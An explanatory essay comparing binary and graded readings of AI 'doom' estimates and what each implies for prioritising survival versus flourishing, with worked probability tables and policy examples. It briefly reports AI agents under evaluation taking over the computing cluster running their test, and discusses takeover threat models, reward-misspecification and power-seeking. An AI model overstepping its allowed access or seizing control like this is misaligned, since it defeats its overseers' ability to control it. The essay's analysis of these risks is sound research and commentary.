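# Survival or flourishing first: what binary and graded readings of AI doom imply for priorities

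## What an estimate of doom can measure

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to catastrophe. People who work on AI have exchanged such figures for years. The practice reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The figures vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks any such number is a wild guess.

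Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that experts fall back on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophes. This explains part of the spread in their estimates. The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Some speakers mean that every human dies, others that civilisation collapses, and others that humans lose control over society, and a listener who hears only the percentage cannot tell which.

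On a binary reading, doom either happens or does not, and the estimate is the probability that it happens. On a graded reading, doom is a matter of degree, and the estimate is the expected fraction of the future's possible value that will be lost. The choice of reading affects where money and effort should go. If doom is an event, the obvious priority is to prevent it. If doom is lost value, the estimate also counts the loss in futures where everyone survives but civilisation achieves only a small part of what it could have, so work on institutions and values starts to compete with work on survival.

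### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

Even "extinction" has two senses. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first considers defining the worst case as the end of the human species, and finds two problems. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the definition should cover only premature extinction. Second, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if its successors, whether evolved from humans or built by them, have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Her better candidate is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

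If AI systems killed everyone and then ran a civilisation of their own, the human species would be extinct, but Earth-originating intelligence would not be. How much value remained would depend on what the systems were like and what they made. Greaves allows that even AI without sentience could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, provided it created great numbers of other beings with good lives.

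In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain lasting control of the world, whether or not humans die. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, gives a concrete test in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He asks whether the systems are in charge as humans are today, and whether a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He also thinks a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

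Existential catastrophe is the widest of these terms, covering extinction and any other event that permanently and drastically reduces what the future could be worth. Writers usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2013 of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord's shorter 2020 version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves's examples of catastrophes short of extinction include a nuclear war that leaves the survivors permanently at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

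*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. These can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Unlike the other two, disempowerment does not require a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, stay alive and even prosperous, and eventually find that they had no realistic way to regain control.

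### The two readings, exactly

V is the value of the future, on a scale where zero is the value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, the baseline Greaves uses, and one is the value of the best feasible future. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of that value, and mostly great if it has at least 50%.

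On the binary reading, an estimate of doom is P(V < t), the probability that the value of the future, V, falls below some threshold t. On the graded reading, it is 1 − E[V], where E[V] is the expected value of the future, the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose someone holds these beliefs:

| Probability | Value of the future, V | Contribution to E[V] |
|---|---|---|
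| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The contributions add up to 0.135, so the expected loss is 86.5%. The binary figure depends on where the person draws the line. With a threshold of 0.001, only the worthless future counts as doom, and the figure is 20%. With a threshold of 0.1, the future worth 0.01 also counts, and the figure rises to 70%. With a threshold of 0.5, it is 90%. A person with these beliefs could honestly give any of these four answers when asked for an estimate of doom, though the highest is more than four times the lowest.

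Two people can also report the same P(doom) but expect very different losses. A second person gives 20% to a worthless future and 80% to a future worth 0.9. At a threshold of 0.001, both people report a P(doom) of 20%, so they would give the same answer in a survey about extinction. But the second person's expected loss is 28%, against 86.5% for the first, because they disagree about how good the future would be if humanity survives.

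As long as V stays between 0 and 1, the graded figure (expected loss) exactly equals the average of the binary figure, P(V < t), over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. In the four-outcome example, the binary figure is 20% for thresholds up to 0.01, 70% from 0.01 to 0.2, 90% from 0.2 to 0.9, and 100% from 0.9 to 1. Weighting each figure by the width of its band gives 0.002 + 0.133 + 0.63 + 0.1 = 0.865. Someone who gives a graded estimate is in effect weighting all thresholds equally instead of picking one. The choice of threshold stops mattering only if every possible future is worth either 0 or 1, and then the binary and graded figures are the same.

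V is negative for a future that contains more bad than good, and enough probability on such futures would push a graded estimate above 100%. The top of the scale is the best future the forecaster considers feasible. Someone who thinks humanity will never settle other star systems sets the top lower than someone who expects it to settle galaxies, and so gives the same comfortable civilisation on Earth a higher V. Two people can therefore give different graded estimates while expecting much the same events.

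A low V also doesn't have to mean misery. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like the present one without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things people now want. He thinks the step from today's world to that utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. A V of 0.01 therefore doesn't imply a world in ruins. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one side of the conversation concedes that measuring everything as a fraction of the best can make a low-scoring future sound barren or hollow, but calls that inference a mistake.

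### What people's estimates have been about

Few public estimates come with a threshold or even a named event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate has an event and a date, which is about as clear as these statements get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That description would fit almost any threshold below the middle of the scale, so we cannot tell from the two numbers which man is more worried.

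Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much one careful person's answers can differ depending on the outcome in question. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by still smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. At least 24 of those 46 percentage points must therefore be futures without an AI takeover, and at least 26 must be futures in which most people do not die in that period. He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

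All three figures are binary, and they don't yield a graded estimate because he did not say how much value the messed-up futures would keep or how good the other 54% would be. If the messed-up futures keep half their value and the rest are near-best, the expected loss is modest. If the "good" 54% mostly look like the common-sense utopia, and MacAskill is right about how much value that utopia has, the expected loss could be above 90%.

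Christiano's more recent figures add two further sources of confusion, the time horizon and the condition. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In his lecture that November, he put the chance of takeover at something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped for a much lower probability because he did not expect them to do that. A headline writer could accurately attribute either 15% or 50% to him in the same season.

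The gap is widest in a case discussed on LessWrong, an online forum. In it, AI systems take over the roughly four billion galaxies reachable from Earth and leave humans the solar system. Nobody dies, and people live well. Many would say this is not doom. The person who proposed the case thinks it is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity has permanently lost nearly everything it could have had. Someone who expects this sort of outcome can therefore consistently give a P(doom) of 20% and a 90% to 98% probability of existential catastrophe.

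V in this case depends on how value relates to resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, one star system among four billion galaxies is worth less than a four-billionth of the best feasible future, which is below any threshold anyone is likely to set. If most of what matters fits inside one solar system, V could be high.

Other participants did not accept the classification. One objected that Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes AI systems built by humans, so the loss depends on whether those systems do something worthwhile with the galaxies. Another said that people judge the future from where they stand now, and that it is absurd to group the loss of resources nobody yet has with the violent death of everyone. A third would reserve the term for futures that lose more than 99.999% of their potential, arguing that even 1% of it would be astonishingly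 good. This third proposal sets t at 0.00001, which shows how much the classification depends on the threshold.

### Trouble with defining catastrophe by lost value

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value lost. In the simplest version, it is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Suppose a person helps a stranger across the road, and the delay changes who is later born, which unforeseeably leads to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. By this definition, the help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that a little strange but perhaps tolerable, since it gives no one a reason to stop helping strangers. Refusing to help was just as likely to have started such a chain of events.

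A natural repair is to replace value with expected value. An event C is then a catastrophe if learning that C happens would cut the expected value of the future by more than a fraction α, measured against what immediate extinction would cost. With extinction set at zero, the condition is

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × E[V],

where E[V | C] is the expected value given that C happens. Greaves tests this with a secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and AI makes it permanent, but only the inner circle knows that. Everyone else still has reasonable hopes of overthrowing it. If the public discovered the truth, expected value by its lights would collapse, so the discovery would meet the condition. Yet the discovery harms nothing; the catastrophe came with the takeover. Her preferred fix is to ask what an event would cause instead of what it would be evidence for.

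Defining catastrophe as a loss of "potential", as Bostrom and Ord do, raises a different problem. If potential means the best future that is still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed almost none of it, because that future is still possible. That seems plainly wrong. The obvious fix is to take into account how likely each future is, and Greaves concludes that a sound definition based on potential is then equivalent to one based on expected value.

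The cut-off is vague in every version. She suggests that α might be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable, and she thinks this vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

Greaves's formula also differs from a threshold on V because it compares an event with what people currently expect, whereas the threshold compares a future with the best feasible one. Under the four-outcome beliefs, expected value is 0.135. An event that settled the future at 0.01 would remove about 93% of that, so it would be a catastrophe even with α at 90%. An event that settled the future at 0.2 would raise expected value, so it would be an improvement for Greaves but doom for anyone who sets the threshold at 0.5. If someone's expectations are bleak, few events count as catastrophes in Greaves's sense, because there is little expected value left to lose.

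The puzzles about roads and secret dictatorships are about which event counts as doom. The graded estimate 1 − E[V] avoids them because it does not depend on picking out an event. But it requires a value for every possible future, including those nobody would call catastrophic, which people have thought about least.

### From a measure to a priority

Choosing what to work on takes more than knowing how much is at stake. MacAskill compares problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much value is at stake. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem, which matters because the first money and effort usually go to the easier gains. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would produce. A vast problem can be a poor use of the next million dollars if thousands of capable people are already working on it, or if nothing they do makes a difference.

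The choice between a binary and a graded reading most directly affects how we measure a problem's scale. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so a problem's scale is how much it lowers that probability. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the SF model, which instead approximates the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how well things go if we do.

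## Why a binary reading puts survival first

The argument from a binary reading of doom to Maxipok has four premises:

1. One kind of event would destroy nearly all of the future's value.
2. That event is fairly likely.
3. Extra money and effort can make it less likely.
4. The futures in which it doesn't happen are all worth about the same, or people today can't influence which of them comes about.

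If all four are true, the next dollar should go to preventing the event, because spending it on anything else would not change the value of the future by much.

A binary estimate supplies the first two premises. Defining doom as a future below some very low threshold makes premise 1 true by definition, and P(doom) is the probability used in premise 2. The estimate has no bearing on premise 3, since someone could be confident that the risk is 30% and also think that no amount of spending would change it. Premise 4 is easy to miss because a binary estimate groups together every future above the threshold and gives only their combined probability. Someone who then tries only to raise that probability is acting as if all those futures were equally good.

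### Bostrom's argument

The best-known version of this argument, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), began by estimating how many potential lives are lost while humanity stays on one planet. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that future engineers could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ simulated lives, so each century of delay in settling it loses about that many, or 10²⁹ per second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

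Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For anyone trying to maximise total well-being, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thought the conclusion also held on many other moral views, as long as they don't count a life for much less because it is one of very many or because it lies far in the future.

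In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom repeated the argument without space travel or simulated minds. If Earth could still support 10¹⁶ lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. The paper also sets out Maxipok, which Bostrom offered as an aid to setting priorities. He called it at best a rule of thumb, because people have moral aims other than preventing existential catastrophe.

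In the 2003 argument, Bostrom compares safety with speed but not with the quality of the future. A ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so reducing risk matters far more than speed. But a permanent 1% improvement in that future would be worth about ten million years of it, about as much as cutting the risk by one percentage point. The vast size of the future therefore gives survival no advantage over permanent improvements, and Bostrom needs premise 4 to rank survival above them.

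*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, expresses this in a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, with the value after a catastrophe set at zero. Compared with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the resources, an action x adds

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures that avoid it. The essay's precise version of Maxipok is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best on the first term alone.

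The essay's counterexample is a world where small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from that source from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable for ever. If the freer future is worth 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the loss of value subtracts 0.05. Creating the government therefore lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, even though it is the right choice under maxipok.

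Bostrom anticipated the difficulty, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. The claim that they divide this way is called Dichotomy. If it is true, and differences within each group are tiny compared with the gap between the groups, the second term cannot be large. Anyone who sets a budget directly from a P(doom) relies on the same condition, whether or not they state it.

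### The case from people alive now

Someone who places no value on future generations can still give survival a high priority. In 2003 Bostrom considered a view on which extinction is bad only for the people it harms. If nobody now alive will live to see other star systems, extinction takes an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that a person with this view should work wherever they could contribute most. If some people now alive might live long enough to share in a vastly richer future, they would lose far more from extinction. But reaching that future quickly would matter too, because they could die of old age before it arrived.

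Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk also stays constant over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

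The AI figure in this calculation may be too high. Ord's 10% is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which could include a takeover that leaves most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley use it as the probability of an event that kills 5 billion people. Their pandemic figure is probably too low, as they point out, because a pandemic could kill that many people without permanently destroying humanity's prospects.

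Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns a risk of this size into a budget by using the $10 million at which US policymakers generally value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (around $86,000, according to Stanford GSB, 2026). If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

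*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a still higher figure. Even if the risk were as low as the AI scientist Yann LeCun estimates, a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But the model's planner pays to remove the risk completely, and nobody knows how to do that. Both calculations mostly show how much success would be worth, so the argument still depends on premise 3.

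Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's central conclusion hard to dispute but notes that Jones doesn't say who would pay. A country that pays to make AI safer also protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

The case based on the interests of people alive now doesn't depend on premise 1 or premise 4. A person who expects survivors to build a future worth 0.01 has as much reason to avoid dying in the next decade as one who expects a future worth 0.9. But this case justifies spending only until further reductions in risk cost more than they are worth to people now alive. Bostrom's argument has no such limit, and Shulman and Thornley object that it would impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. They think voters would reject this, and that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential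 risk by almost as much. The case based on people alive now gives less reason to prevent a takeover that kills nobody, because most of the benefit in these calculations comes from preventing deaths.

### What survival work consists of

On a binary reading, reducing risk by a percentage point is worth the same whichever danger the risk comes from. Survival work therefore includes both pandemic defence and alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Shulman and Thornley's examples of pandemic defence include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories and better ways to detect engineered pathogens. Survival work also includes testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, containing models during training and limiting how fast developers make them more capable.

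OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity.

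The same August announcement cited a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. The introduction to the lectures by Christiano describes the incident as unfolding almost like an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles or aim for full control.

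OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the stricter regime that followed. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and looks for weaknesses by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepts that the new requirements slow its releases.

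The Preparedness Framework also shows what a focus on events can leave out. OpenAI prioritises risks that are, among other things, measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable". It deals with persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. If persuasive chatbots slowly made public debate worse, a society could settle for a much poorer future without any model crossing a threshold.

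Governments have also begun to make human control the central aim. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. Its core principle, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that humans should always keep control of AI systems. Under the proposal, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check the developers' work. Another aim is for AI to be a force for good, which is the vaguest of the aims and the only one mainly about what people do with the technology.

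Burnham drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The Compact is still a proposal. Burnham hopes countries will sign it at a summit in November 2027, but US President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (AP, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

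AP also reports that the British institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. One per cent of US GDP, which Jones found worth spending in most scenarios, would be nearly $300 billion. The American institute accounts for only part of US spending on AI safety, which also includes companies' own money, but the comparison suggests that survival work is still neglected.

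OpenAI proposed limits on AI development on the same day as Burnham's speech. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), the company wants leading developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI said it would rather forgo superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than risk losing control of the future.

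### When the estimates are very high

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are close to certain that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to catastrophe. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training gives AI systems aims that nobody chose, much as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. A superintelligent system would pursue those aims in ways its makers could not foresee. It would achieve almost any aim better with more resources and no humans able to interfere. They therefore want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

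Shulman and Thornley give a small example of the first step. Researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, they found that the model had instead learned to go as far right as possible. This supports the claim that training can produce unintended aims, but it falls far short of showing that a superintelligent system would kill everyone.

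Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different aims would all give an AI system reason to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI. If such challenges succeed, they weaken premise 2, and the paper suggests that poverty, global health and climate change may then become relatively more attractive causes. A lower P(doom) therefore doesn't automatically favour work on the quality of the far future.

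Near-certainty is also hard to reach by an argument with many steps. If five precautions must all fail for a catastrophe to happen, and each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is only 59% if the failures are independent. Pessimists can reply that the failures are linked, because if the first four precautions have failed, the problem is probably harder than people hoped, and the chance that the fifth fails should be well above 90%. Much of the difference between a 50% estimate and a 95% estimate could come from how closely people think these failures are linked.

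Christiano's position is less extreme, but he expects the danger soon. In his first Hinton Lecture, in Toronto on 9 November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, before the proposed summit on the Manchester Compact would normally produce results. The next day, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he had low confidence in the data.

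He has no quantitative model behind the takeover estimate and regards any number as a subjective opinion. But he told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies at least a 20% chance of dying because of AI.

Estimates this high favour survival work on a graded reading too. Suppose that a takeover would leave nothing of value, and that a programme would add 0.1 to the value of the future if humanity avoids one. With a 2% risk of takeover, the programme adds 0.098 in expectation. With a 50% risk it adds 0.05, and with a 95% risk only 0.005. Halving the risk, by contrast, helps more when the risk is higher. Cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the expected value of the future by about 1%, while cutting it from 50% to 25% raises it by half. Cutting it from 95% to 47.5% makes the expected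 value more than ten times as large. These proportions are the same whether the futures without a takeover are near-best or mediocre.

However, halving a 95% risk may be much harder than halving a 2% risk. People who give very high estimates often do so because they expect most precautions to fail, so the same beliefs can strengthen premise 2 and weaken premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect alignment research to succeed in time, so they put their hopes in a ban. Christiano sees more room for technical work. According to Zvi's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks developers should pause progress on frontier algorithms and put their effort into alignment and security until both are ready for more powerful systems.

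## How a graded reading changes the arithmetic

A graded estimate of doom combines the risk that civilisation ends up with a worthless future and the risk that it survives but makes poor use of what it has. The SF model, which MacAskill published with Philip Trammell in 2025, separates the two so that people can compare work on each. S, for Surviving, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The model multiplies S by F, so the graded estimate of doom is roughly 1 − SF.

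### Deriving the model

MacAskill and Trammell measure the value of a future by how much better or worse the universe is because of intelligent life that began on Earth. They split an action's expected value into its effects up to 2100 and those afterwards, and set the first part aside. This relies on longtermism, here the view that the far future matters so much that the best action overall must be close to the best for the far future.

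Suppose that survival means nothing has happened by 2100 to lock in a future worth exactly zero. Futures without survival then contribute nothing, so

E[V] = P(survive this century) × E[V | survive this century].

A civilisation that gets through this century could still fail in the next. Let q be the probability that it lasts for something like a billion years, given that it makes it to 2100. If it fails well before then, it realises almost none of the value at stake, so MacAskill and Trammell drop that case:

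E[V] ≈ P(survive this century) × q × E[V | survive this century and later ones].

They assume that nobody today can change q and that q is the same for every action being compared. Multiplying every option by the same number cannot change their ranking, so they divide q out.

A future under misaligned AI would probably have some value, however small. If only a future worth exactly zero counts as a failure to survive, most of what people now do to prevent existential catastrophe would therefore count as improving the quality of surviving futures. MacAskill and Trammell instead call a future near-zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, where 100% is the value of the best feasible future. S becomes the probability that nothing this century essentially guarantees a near-zero future, and E[V] ≈ S × F, up to the constant q.

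This last step introduces little error. If S is 0.8, the near-zero futures have a combined probability of 0.2 and are worth at most 0.001 each, so ignoring them changes the total by no more than 0.0002.

The cut-off has an awkward consequence for AI takeover. Suppose someone gives takeover a 40% probability and thinks half of all takeovers would leave nothing of value, while the other half would leave an AI civilisation worth 0.05. If takeover is the only danger, that person's S is 0.8, even though their P(doom) might be 40%. Alignment research raises S when it prevents a takeover that would leave nothing of value, and F when it prevents one of the other kind. MacAskill and Trammell admit this is unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that distinction too blurry. They also think that a future outside human control could be worth a good deal,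 and that some people should try to improve such futures.

### Which problem is larger

MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, figures close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise S to 1 and expected value to 0.1, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise expected value to 0.8, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

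This is because S has much less room to grow. Doubling either number would double expected value, but S can rise by only a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, while F could rise tenfold.

More generally, the gain from ending non-flourishing is S(1 − F), and the gain from ending non-survival is (1 − S)F. The first is larger when S is greater than F and smaller when S is less than F. For five pairs of values, the fourth column of the table compares one extra percentage point of F with one extra point of S, and the last column compares solving each problem completely.

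| S | F | Expected loss | Gain per point, F ÷ S | Gain from full solution, F ÷ S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 67.5% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 92% | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95.3% | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 92% | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Forethought's supplement treats 1.9 to 9,801 as a reasonable range. It leans towards the upper end and settles on about 100.

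Solving 1% of each problem gives the same ratios as solving all of it, but 1% of a large gap is much more than 1% of a small one. When S is 0.99 and F is 0.01, closing 1% of the gap in F nearly doubles F, while closing 1% of the gap in S lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. The ratio of 9,801 is therefore a good guide to where the next dollar should go only if those two changes would take similar effort. If the same effort raised S or F by the same number of percentage points, the ratio would be 99. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the measure that gives the larger ratio because it fits their definition of scale, and they deal with effort separately, under tractability.

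The second and last rows have the same expected loss, 92%, but opposite implications for priorities. Someone with S = 0.1 and F = 0.8 thinks humanity will probably not survive but would do very well if it did. By that person's estimates, guaranteeing survival would gain 72 points, while guaranteeing flourishing if humanity survives would gain only two. Deciding which kind of work should come first therefore requires separate values for S and F, not just a single graded estimate of doom.

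The comparison also shows how low F must be before flourishing becomes the larger problem. At S = 0.5, any F below 0.5 is enough. Someone as worried as Yudkowsky and Soares, with S at perhaps 0.05, would have to expect survivors to achieve less than a twentieth of what they could. MacAskill thinks F is low because he sees near-best futures as a narrow target that people are unlikely to aim at.

### How the threshold can reverse the ranking

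S and F both depend on where the line for "near-zero" falls. Take the four-outcome example again, with a 20% chance of a future worth 0, 50% of one worth 0.01, 20% of one worth 0.2, and 10% of one worth 0.9. Here are the two problems under two thresholds:

| Threshold | S | F | Gain from ending non-survival | Gain from ending non-flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.169 | 0.034 | 0.665 |
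| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.433 | 0.303 | 0.170 |

At the lower threshold, which MacAskill and Trammell use, flourishing is the larger problem by about 20 to 1. At the higher one, survival is larger by nearly 2 to 1. The person's beliefs about the future are the same in both rows, and only the classification of the future worth 0.01 changes. It counts as poor survival under the lower threshold, which lowers F, and as a catastrophe under the higher one, which lowers S.

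MacAskill and Trammell defend their threshold as close to how people use the term "existential catastrophe", which is debatable. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and losing 99% of what was possible sounds drastic. Greaves found the concept vague enough to allow different cut-offs. Someone using Bostrom's definition could accept everything MacAskill believes about a comfortable future worth 0.01, call that future an existential catastrophe, and still conclude that reducing existential risk is the top priority.

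Part of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about what counts as "doom". The rest is about what particular actions would achieve, and changing the threshold for doom doesn't affect that.

### The effect of a single action

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses a two-term formula for an action's impact. The first term, (Pₓ − P_b)K_b, is the action's existential impact, and the second, Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b), is its trajectory impact. P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the value expected if catastrophe is avoided.

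A programme that moves ten percentage points of probability from the future worth 0.01 to the one worth 0.2 has a true benefit of 0.1 × 0.19, or 0.019. With the threshold at 0.001, P stays at 0.8 and K rises from 0.169 to 0.193, so the whole benefit is trajectory impact.

With the threshold at 0.1, P rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the existential impact is 0.1 × 0.433, or 0.043. But the newly rescued futures are worth only 0.2, well below the average for survivors, so K falls to 0.375 and the trajectory impact is −0.023, which brings the total to 0.02. The remaining difference of 0.001 comes from the formula counting the future worth 0.01 as worth nothing. Someone who used the higher threshold and followed Maxipok in looking only at existential impact would estimate the programme's benefit at more than twice its real value.

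In the essay's world-government example, ending the 1% extinction risk has an existential impact of +0.01, and the permanent 5% loss of value is a trajectory impact of −0.05. If the extinction risk without the government were r, the freer world would have an expected value of 1 − r, against 0.95 with the government. The government is therefore a mistake when r is 1%, but it would be the better choice if r were above 5%. If terrorists had a 20% chance of killing everyone, it would clearly be worth having. Under Maxipok, the government is the right choice in both cases, because the 5% loss doesn't count.

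The loss also counts for this much only if it lasts for all of future time. If the government relaxed its control after a few centuries, the loss would be tiny compared with a 1% risk to everything that came later.

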